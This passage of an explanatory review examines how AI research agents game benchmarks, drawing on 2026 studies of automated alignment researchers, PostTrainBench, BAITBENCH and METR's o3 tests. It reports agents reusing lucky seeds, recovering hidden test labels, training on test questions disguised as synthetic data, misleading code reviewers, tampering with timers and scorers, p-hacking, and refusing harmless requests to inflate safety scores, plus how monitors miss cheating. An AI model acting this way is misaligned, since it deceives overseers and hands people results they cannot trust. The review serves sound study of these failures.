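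Hidden scoring doesn't remove the selection effect either, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported scores on the contests' own test sets, which had not been used to choose the winner.

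## Two trials of automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two trials in which copies of its model Claude did alignment research for a score. In the April trial, the agents could check their test scores as often as they liked. The August trial added a hidden test, code review and several other safeguards. In both trials, agents tried to exploit lucky scores but also produced gains that held up on new data.

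### Learning from a weaker teacher

For the April trial, Wen and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared optimizers) chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns the task from those labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future AI system more capable than they are.

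In the main task, the models saw two chatbot replies and had to say which was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 65% of the time has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.25. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. To score above 0, the student has to use what it learned before it trained on the teacher's labels.

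### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and all of them could read the others' findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, raising PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

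Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher had labeled most confidently, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This method had a PGR of 0.68. None of the four methods that the researchers tuned by hand got above 0.23, although one of them also used the teacher's confident labels. Such a small change in method may not explain the whole difference. Better tuning probably contributed, and repeated selection on the test score may have too.

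The agents had many opportunities for such selection. The researchers kept the test labels on a separate server, but the agents could submit predictions any number of times and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set.

### How the agents exploited the scoring

In the most extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process, so each round built on the previous round's lucky result. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, used seeds properly by training 16 models with different seeds and combining their predictions, which reduces noise and requires no test scores.

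The agents also found shortcuts in two other datasets, where the task was to judge whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents grouped the programs by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more reliable. They also ran the programs against their own tests to get the labels without using the teacher or the student. Some agents recovered hidden test labels through the scoring service.

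Human researchers have often picked lucky seeds and trained models that relied on dataset shortcuts. Recovering test labels is plain cheating, and running the programs solves a different problem from the one the researchers set. The April trial therefore only partly supports treating human failures as a precedent for AI agents.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

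Each dataset also had a second test set made of different material, such as AIME competition problems for mathematics. These out-of-distribution tests are meant to expose methods that rely on quirks of the training data, but in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited shortcuts passed them. New data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, and the most common answer may well be right for competition problems too. The researchers therefore let the agents compete only on the chat data, which had been harder to exploit, and kept the other two datasets for checking the results.

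Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the team detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts. Neither the summary nor the full report estimates how much lucky seeds added to the 0.97.

### Which ideas carried over

The researchers then applied two of the agents' chat methods to mathematics and coding, allowing only the hyperparameters to change. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, the latter twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. That method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

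The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the best method did not depend on luck with the chat test questions. Retuning may have inflated the score slightly, but not enough to explain it. Two methods are too few to show how often agents' ideas carry over.

A third method did less well at production scale. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but its PGR on the chat data was 0.78 in the full report, well below the record. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they elicited the model's knowledge poorly. They had asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They did not test this explanation, and the method that scored 0.97 has apparently never had a production trial.

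### Ten faults and a stricter procedure

In the August trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception (stating something false despite having the correct information) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They typically tried 150 to 200 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

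Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps scores 43% overall, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore gains little by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

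Every method went through the same steps.

1. The agent wrote a short paper that described the method and why it should work. The system froze this text before training, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result.
2. A Claude monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
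3. The agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers. A separate program scored it and returned only summary figures.
4. The program disqualified models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.
5. The researchers kept one further benchmark for each fault in an account that the agents could not open, and used it to test whether the gains carried over.

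The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

The researchers next picked, for each fault, the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score. They tested it with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke the fault and another judges the conversation. Chen and colleagues note that this choice made the hidden benchmark a validation set, while Petri remained an untouched test. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although that test reused the benchmark used to pick the methods.

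Beating an untrained model is a weak test, however. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought little extra safety. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limits, or the top scores may have differed by luck. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two faults, too few to tell which explanation is right.

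The check on general ability was also too loose to catch most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result looks much better than the production attempt in April, but Petri scores guided the search this time, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

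### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to improve. One team worked on a prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two others that the agents had not worked on, the winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it did worse than no training. But the method did carry over to one unfamiliar test, the hidden benchmark, where a chart in the same paper shows it closing 69.4% of the gap.

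A larger experiment covered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but its winning method barely changed the average of three other scores. Chen and colleagues explain in the web version that one of those three measured whether the model still answered harmless requests. The average therefore mixes safety with helpfulness.

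These failures differ from benchmark overfitting in the narrow sense, because the other benchmarks used different attacks and scoring rules. Human researchers who worked on only one benchmark might have done no better, but the trial did not test this.

The jailbreak experiment also showed that refusing more requests is an easy way to raise a safety score. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%. Something similar happened when twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters. Without a check on refusals, the winner would have been a much less useful model that scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best permitted score was 21.6.

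### What the monitors caught

After each run, Claude models searched the agents' trajectories for signs of cheating. A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on one method, including its written reasoning. One model scored each trajectory piece by piece, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%.

| Type of cheating | Trajectories |
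| --- | --- |
| Resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step | 8 |

Some trajectories belong to more than one type. One agent described resubmission as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 was the method reported for its fault.

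The true rate could be higher. Opus reviewed only records the other model had flagged, and Chen and colleagues do not estimate how many cases that model missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The agents and monitors were also closely related models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that research agents can make correlated errors because they share weights, training and data, and a monitor from the same family might overlook the same problems they do.

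The rules count resubmitting an unchanged method as cheating, but an agent can get another random draw by making the kind of useless tweak Picard described, and still appear to be doing research.

Claude agents at Arcadia Impact, a research organization outside Anthropic, did this openly. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, one agent decided that differences between the leading scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. Scoring on held-out data did not prevent this. The researcher in charge at first reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team discovered the problem by copying the agents' conversations partway through the run and, in the copies, asking the agents what they were trying to do.

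In another Arcadia run, language models graded a blog post and gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents kept resubmitting identical text, even after the researchers told them to stop. Their task was to argue for a fixed conclusion, which may have suggested that honesty mattered less. In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise their score any further, they devised harder tests of their own and produced a useful result. A repeat run had a similar outcome. This suggests that pursuing a score causes some of the bad practice, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

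### Uneven contests with human researchers

In both Anthropic trials, agents reportedly outperformed people, but neither comparison was even. In the April trial, two people had seven days to tune four existing methods. The agents had 800 hours, could invent or combine any methods, and started with the code for the human baselines. The result shows that a large search beat a small tuning effort, but not that agents have better ideas or tune better than people. A fairer test would also have given agents the same budget to tune only the four existing methods, as *Automating ML for Science* did for its published methods. People designed this comparison, so the agents were not responsible for the weak baseline.

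In August, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each proposal but could not test or revise it. Anthropic's team implemented each method and trained with it using three seeds. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw a score after each. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the researchers' and agents' results as directly comparable, and acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result. The benchmarks averaged only about 200 questions, so luck could add several points to a score.

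The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, or about 32 agent-hours, since five agents worked at once. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The scoring rule gives zero to a method that fails on one benchmark, which a researcher might have fixed after a single test run.

A chart from Anthropic makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. For deception, it shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, and the 20% is the average of six untested proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the human method closed about 68%.

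Another experiment suggests that feedback mattered more than the starting idea. Thirty teams of agents began with a human proposal and thirty chose their own direction, and both groups reached similar scores. The best human and agent methods for reducing deception also shared the core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

### Why no single safeguard gets the credit

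The two trials differed in almost every respect, so we cannot conclude that the safeguards added in August solved the problems seen in April.

| | April trial | August trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Learn from a weak teacher | Reduce ten faults in small models |
| What agents submitted | Predictions | A trained model |
| Score to improve | One PGR | Three to five benchmarks combined |
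| Independent checks | Two other datasets | A hidden benchmark and Petri |
| Review of code before scoring | None reported | Every method |
| Description frozen before results | None reported | Every method |
| Cheating found | Several kinds, no rate given | 39 of 1,601 trajectories |

Cheating may not have become rarer, since Wen and colleagues did not count how often it happened. The two trials also measured success differently. In August, a method passed the hidden test if it beat an untrained model, while in April, methods had to recover as much of a performance gap as possible on a new kind of task.

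Some safeguards plausibly made a difference on their own. Requiring an agent to submit a trained model prevents it from simply handing in answers it got from running programs. Code review can stop an agent from training on benchmark data, but it cannot remove luck from a score. A frozen description prevents an agent from inventing an explanation afterwards, though the one it wrote beforehand may still be wrong.

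Chen and colleagues compared combined benchmarks with single ones, and their results suggest that using several benchmarks helps methods carry over, but the comparison did not measure cheating. They also removed the agents' shared forum, literature review and internet access, but these were research aids rather than safeguards, and they ran each condition only once. They did not repeat the trial without code review, frozen descriptions or hidden data. The researchers introduced these safeguards together, as with hidden scoring on Kaggle contests, so identifying which ones matter would require running the same agents on the same task and removing one safeguard at a time.

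## What agents did when set to train better models

The agents in the April alignment trial picked lucky seeds and also recovered hidden test labels. Other runs where agents had to train better models had the same mixture of ordinary score-chasing within the rules (tuning, retrying and selecting) and rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions when the instructions forbade it. Human researchers' record is a much better guide to the score-chasing than to the rule-breaking.

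### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent work unsupervised to improve the training of a language model. Garry's List reproduces part of Karpathy's description of how the program's loop works.

1. The agent edits the training script. It may change the network design, the optimizer or any hyperparameter.
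2. The script trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
3. The script measures the model's loss on validation text. The unit is bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies.
4. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

The rule accepts any improvement, however small. Suppose an agent made 700 changes that had no real effect, so the scores varied only by chance around the same average. The first change would beat the baseline with probability 1/2, the second would beat both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to about six, which is how many useless changes the loop would keep on average. Some of these could just be changes to the random seed.

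Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training, according to Fortune (2026). That is about three times as many as luck alone would produce under a simple model of chance. Karpathy got stronger evidence by trying the same 20 changes on a network twice as deep, which competes on a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the baseline by hand, so the gain wasn't due to an untuned baseline.

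The 20 changes were tested together on the larger network, so a few of them could still be useless. In a second round, the agent cut the time needed to match GPT-2 further, to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News that the agent had been told to look for ideas in another speed project, and that it had added new network components as well as tuning settings. A reader asked whether the lower validation loss meant the models were better in general, and matching GPT-2 sooner is only a partial answer.

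Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran autoresearch with five agents and saw no clear cheating. They then told agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results, and set impossible targets, but still saw none. They ran few trials. They suspect that autoresearch's detailed instructions, including one to log every experiment, made cheating less likely. The agents could also always find more legitimate settings to adjust. Prasad and colleagues were looking for cheating, so a lucky change that the loop kept would not have counted.

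### One good change, then seeds and learning rates

*Automating ML for Science* describes what agents do with a long run and plenty of computing power. Four agents each had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. They tended to propose varied ideas early on and then narrow their search. For example, an agent would find within the first hour that a particular activation function helped, and spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it. (An activation function is the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input.)

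The study reports that agents "often" tuned the random seed but gives no count. The closest figures are for hyperparameter tuning in general, which was among the methods Claude Opus 4.6 used on 56% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 48% and Codex on 44%. Tuning a learning rate can improve a method, but changing the seed only produces another run of the same method. The seed tuning probably wasted computing time more than it inflated scores, because the agents never saw the test sets and the official score on 12 of the 20 benchmarks is an average over several seeds or several divisions of the data.

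The study's headline claim, that agents improved on the published best for every benchmark, involves a selection effect because it counts only the best of the four agents on each benchmark, chosen by test score. Claude Opus alone did worse than the published model on two benchmarks. Some of the smallest improvements, such as 1.1% on a protein benchmark, could be luck, but that is much less likely for the largest, a 64.4% reduction in error on an electricity grid benchmark. Claude Opus improved results by an average of 10.4%, but the median was 5.6%, because two benchmarks accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

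The narrowing depended partly on the agents' instructions. The researchers wrote three sets of advice, one of which made the agent ask itself every hour whether it was designing creative experiments or just tweaking hyperparameters. The average gain rose to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. The advice also covered better use of the processors, so the increases can't all be attributed to the hourly question.

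In a pilot before the main study, the researchers tried 12 tasks using the original code and data as released. The agent severely gamed the evaluation on five of them. Its methods included reporting only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose between models, changing the scoring program and writing the final answers directly into the code. The first two are familiar from human research. Some of the cheating may have begun as confusion, because much of the original code lacked clear rules about data and scoring. For the main study, the researchers repaired the data splits, hid the test sets and had a separate agent do the final scoring. Auditing agents from three model families then flagged no run, although they had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot.

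### Ten hours to raise one benchmark score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) put fewer barriers between its agents and the test data. The agents' task was post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark, and it had to find or make its own training data. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

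The rules forbade agents from training on the benchmark's test data, changing the scoring program or fine-tuning any model except the one supplied. But agents could run the scoring program as often as they liked, and Prasad and colleagues describe it as scoring the model on the test set. Test-set reuse was therefore part of the task, and the final scores don't show how much it inflated them.

After each run, a judge based on GPT-5.1 Codex read the agent's code and looked for forbidden data or models. A run that failed this check received the untrained model's score. In the results from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own makers had post-trained. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Measured against the higher score, the best agent gained 5 points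 instead of 16.

### What the judge flagged

The judge flagged the most recently tested agents 23 times for training on benchmark data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 broke the rule against this on four benchmarks and MiniMax M2.5 on two, while GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit.
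- Claude Opus copied test problems into data that it presented as synthetic. In one case it also added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.
- Claude Opus looked up which test items its model had failed, then generated training examples aimed at those failures.
- Claude Opus trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

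The first two are cheating by any standard. The third resembles the error analysis that researchers routinely do on a validation set, and the judge's instructions allowed agents to view the test questions as long as they did not train on them. The fourth is a mistake human developers also make, because contamination often comes from datasets nobody has checked.

The public copy of BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions, stores its evaluation questions under the label "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on these questions. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it could also have been a mistake, since the same label could have misled a hurried researcher.

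Submitting somebody else's model was rarer. Kimi K2.5 once submitted the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts had produced only garbage, and admitted this in a note in its code. In earlier tests with simpler instructions, a Claude agent had also downloaded a finished model, and a Codex agent had altered the scoring software.

Claude Opus received 12 flags across 84 runs, and eight of them were on HumanEval, which it was set only 12 times. If each flag belongs to a different run, Claude Opus trained on test problems in 14% of its runs overall, but in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and about 6% of the others.

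Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break rules more often, because Claude Opus had both the highest score and the most flags. Their results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, and the gap between the two agents' scores was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Some violations may come from forgetting. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

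Written rules seem to reduce cheating. Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules that prohibited specific cheats and ran the task five times on HumanEval. The agent cheated in four of the five runs, and a model from one of those four scored 99.4% after two hours. With the original rules, the agent cheated in none of four runs. In another small test without the prohibitions, telling the agent to log each experiment reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. But the samples are tiny, and agents cheated often in the same team's main experiment, where every run included a log.

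### Shortcuts hidden in the data

For that main experiment, Prasad and colleagues built three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on a hidden test set. In the first, rows belonged to groups, such as one customer's records, and the same groups appeared in the training and public test data. A program could look up a group's past average instead of learning a general rule. The hidden set contained only new groups, so the lookup was useless there. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, coin flips decided the labels, so no legitimate method could beat 50%.

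The first two shortcuts are old errors in applied science. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leakage types includes duplicates across training and test sets, and testing a model on the same patients it was trained on. Seven agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, as judged by two language models. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared groups, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips.

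Prasad and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but that term is too strong for half of the runs. In those runs, the goal was the best public score, and the instructions banned direct use of the test labels but did not mention other shortcuts. An agent that used a customer's past average was doing what many Kaggle entrants would do. In the other half, the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and shared groups. The rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so the agents still took most of the shortcuts despite an explicit rule against them. They seldom did so out of ignorance. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged contained signs that the agent knew about the shortcut.

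The low figure for the coin-flip task understates rule-breaking. Agents often read the public test labels and used them to compare models, which the instructions forbade, but the judges were told not to count this unless it affected the submitted program.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models in all three studies, and their records differ greatly between studies.

| | *PostTrainBench* | *BAITBENCH* | *Automating ML for Science*, main study |
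| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 flags in 84 runs | 76.1% of runs | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 62.2% of runs | None |

The studies counted different things, and their tasks offered different opportunities to cheat. In one, an agent had to seek out test questions and train on them to cheat. In another, the shortcut was in the data the agent had been given. In the third, the agent could not access the test data. A flagged run shows that an agent will break a rule under some conditions, but the rate of flagged runs can't be applied to a laboratory with other tasks, rules and safeguards.

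### Research questions without a score

Agents behaved differently when they had no benchmark score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model was built for. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for its own use of the language model and further credit for experiments.

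The human researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help, apart from one software fault, and the reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable. Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons for the failure, and these correspond only loosely to the human patterns.

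| Failure | What happened | Closest human pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Conclusions rested on small, hand-picked or artificial data | Convenient test data and too few measurements |
| Uncreative response to criticism | The agents added caveats instead of redesigning experiments | None of the five |
| Failure to start again | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and tried no new one in the remaining days | None of the five |
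| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their language model budget unspent | None; too little effort, not too much tuning |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit | None of the five |

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to strengthen a claim. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. In a survey before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to select favourable results. Instead, the agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when early tests failed. By contrast, McGreivy and Hakim found that negative results rarely appeared in the fluid simulation papers they examined.

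The negative results were not sound either. After a few detection methods failed, one agent concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Some of the collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for papers that win a high score by deception.

The absence of inflated claims fits the view that pursuing a score causes much of the bad practice, but the comparison is weak. The study covered only two questions, and a repeat of one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. The original authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents did have some scores to pursue, since several AI reviewing tools graded their drafts. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its approval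 in their final reports.

In the study on personas, an agent corrected a weak baseline. Its main claim was that its method of steering a model beat a rival method. After an AI reviewer scored an early draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, the agent gave the rival method the same training budget as its own. Its own method lost its advantage, and the agent withdrew the claim. An agent can evidently make a fair comparison and accept the result, although this one had a critical reviewer and no leaderboard position to lose.

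## Rival precedents, and how agents differ from people

Agents have repeated several failures of human benchmark research, but that alone doesn't make that research their closest precedent. One rival is p-hacking in psychology and medicine, where researchers try different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. Another is specification gaming, often called reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. The relevant kind here is an attack on the scoring itself.

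| | P-hacking | Benchmark chasing | Specification gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of success | A p-value below a threshold, usually 0.05 | A score above the baseline's | Whatever the scoring program returns |
| Typical method | Trying subgroups and models until one is significant | Keeping the best seed, or tuning one method more than its rival | Finding stored answers or altering the scoring program |
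| Usual check | Repeating the study with new subjects | A fresh test set, or a rerun with equal tuning | Reading the code and logs |

### When the target is a threshold

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Suppose a medical researcher tests a useless drug on 20 independent measures of health and counts any p-value of 0.05 or less as significant. There is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one measure passes, and she can then write her paper about that measure. This is the same selection effect as before, except that she selects a result that passes a cut-off instead of the highest result.

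Coding agents do the same when their instructions encourage it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test fixed in advance would have been significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate was 98%. An agent running independent tests on noise would need about 15 to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. Analyses of the same dataset are correlated, so the agents may have needed more, but a program can run dozens of analyses in minutes.

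Agents can also change what counts as support for a hypothesis without changing their estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code tested a hypothesis 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with a stated belief that the hypothesis was true. It declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of the neutral runs and 18 of the others. The difference came from the rule it used to turn estimates into a verdict. It quoted a rule fixed in advance in 10 of its conclusions from the neutral runs, but in only 2 from the others.

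That is the best argument for treating p-hacking as the closer precedent, because research agents write papers as well as programs, and most of the violations that Siow and colleagues found in agents' logs were in the written reports. A benchmark score doesn't involve this kind of verdict, because a program computes it.

P-hacked research and benchmark chasing also tend to fail differently when somebody repeats the work. A p-hacked effect may not exist. An untuned training program usually has room for real improvement, so even a careless search tends to find some, and the typical failure is a gain that is smaller than reported or has a different cause. Agents' scored results look more like those of benchmark chasing. TheEDITS Karpathy's agent made while working on one network also sped up a larger one, and the best method from Anthropic's April trial worked almost as well on mathematics.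 Benchmark research is therefore the better precedent for agents' scored work, while p-hacking is at least as good a precedent for their written conclusions.

### When the scoring itself is the target

The case for specification gaming as a precedent rests on tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model, tried to get impossibly high scores. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that interfered with the clock timing it and fetched the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

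METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. A likely reason for the higher rate is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, but METR notes that the tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

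Instructions hardly reduced cheating. METR tried several wordings on one task, running each 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the AI safety institute MIRI, reproduces some of the results. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95%. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance. Even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

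METR paid people more for higher scores on the same tasks, yet knew of only one person who had cheated as the models did. People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them. The comparison is still strong evidence that the history of human benchmark research leaves out something important about agents.

o3 is an old model now, but newer agents have also broken explicit rules, as when some trained on test questions in *PostTrainBench*. How often they do so depends heavily on what they can reach. In Anthropic's August trial, where agents could neither see the test examples nor touch the scoring program, one of the three main kinds of cheating that Chen and colleagues found was resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. Specification gaming is therefore the closer precedent while the scoring is exposed, and human benchmark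 research becomes the closer one as developers lock it away.

### More attempts and no career

An agent can make far more attempts in a day than a person can, which makes selection effects worse, but less than proportionally. The selection experiment by Si and colleagues involved about ten times as many attempts as a typical human author makes. If all runs are equally good, increasing k from 50 to 500 raises c(k) only from 2.25 to 3.04, so the average inflation grows by about a third. In the adaptive worst case, where error grows as √(k / n), it grows about threefold. But the extra runs also make it easier to test results properly. An agent with 500 runs could use 100 of them for extra seeds and for tuning the baseline.

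An agent also has no career to advance, so it has less reason than a person to hide a failed experiment. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find the truth from the willingness to report it, and observes that work on p-hacking assumes top researchers have the ability but give way to pressure. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to open-ended research did drop claims that failed early tests. But an agent also has less to lose by breaking the rules. Baidu dismissed the leader of its ImageNet team after the controversy over extra submissions, and fear of such consequences probably restrains many people. An agent has no comparable restraint unless training has given it a reason to follow the rules.

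Agents could pick up researchers' habits without sharing their motives, because they learn from published papers, which report far more successes than failures. Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates this distortion, called the null result gap, at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. By a rough calculation, a system that retrieves papers, generates hypotheses and evaluates them automatically would amplify the distortion 2.18 times. These are first-order estimates, and none of the three fields is machine learning, although McGreivy and Hakim's audit of machine learning work on fluid simulation suggests a similar skew. The skew suggests that agents will repeat human failures, but nobody has shown how much of their behaviour comes from it, and the same literature also contains many warnings against bad practice.

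### An analyst that can start again

Agents with complete logs are easier to audit than people, because an auditor can count every attempt. But cheating is still not easy to detect in the logs. METR found five cases in one set of runs by an older Claude model. Checking unusually high scores revealed three of them and having a language model read the transcripts revealed four, so neither method found all five. METR also warns that if developers penalise the cheating a monitor catches, training may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

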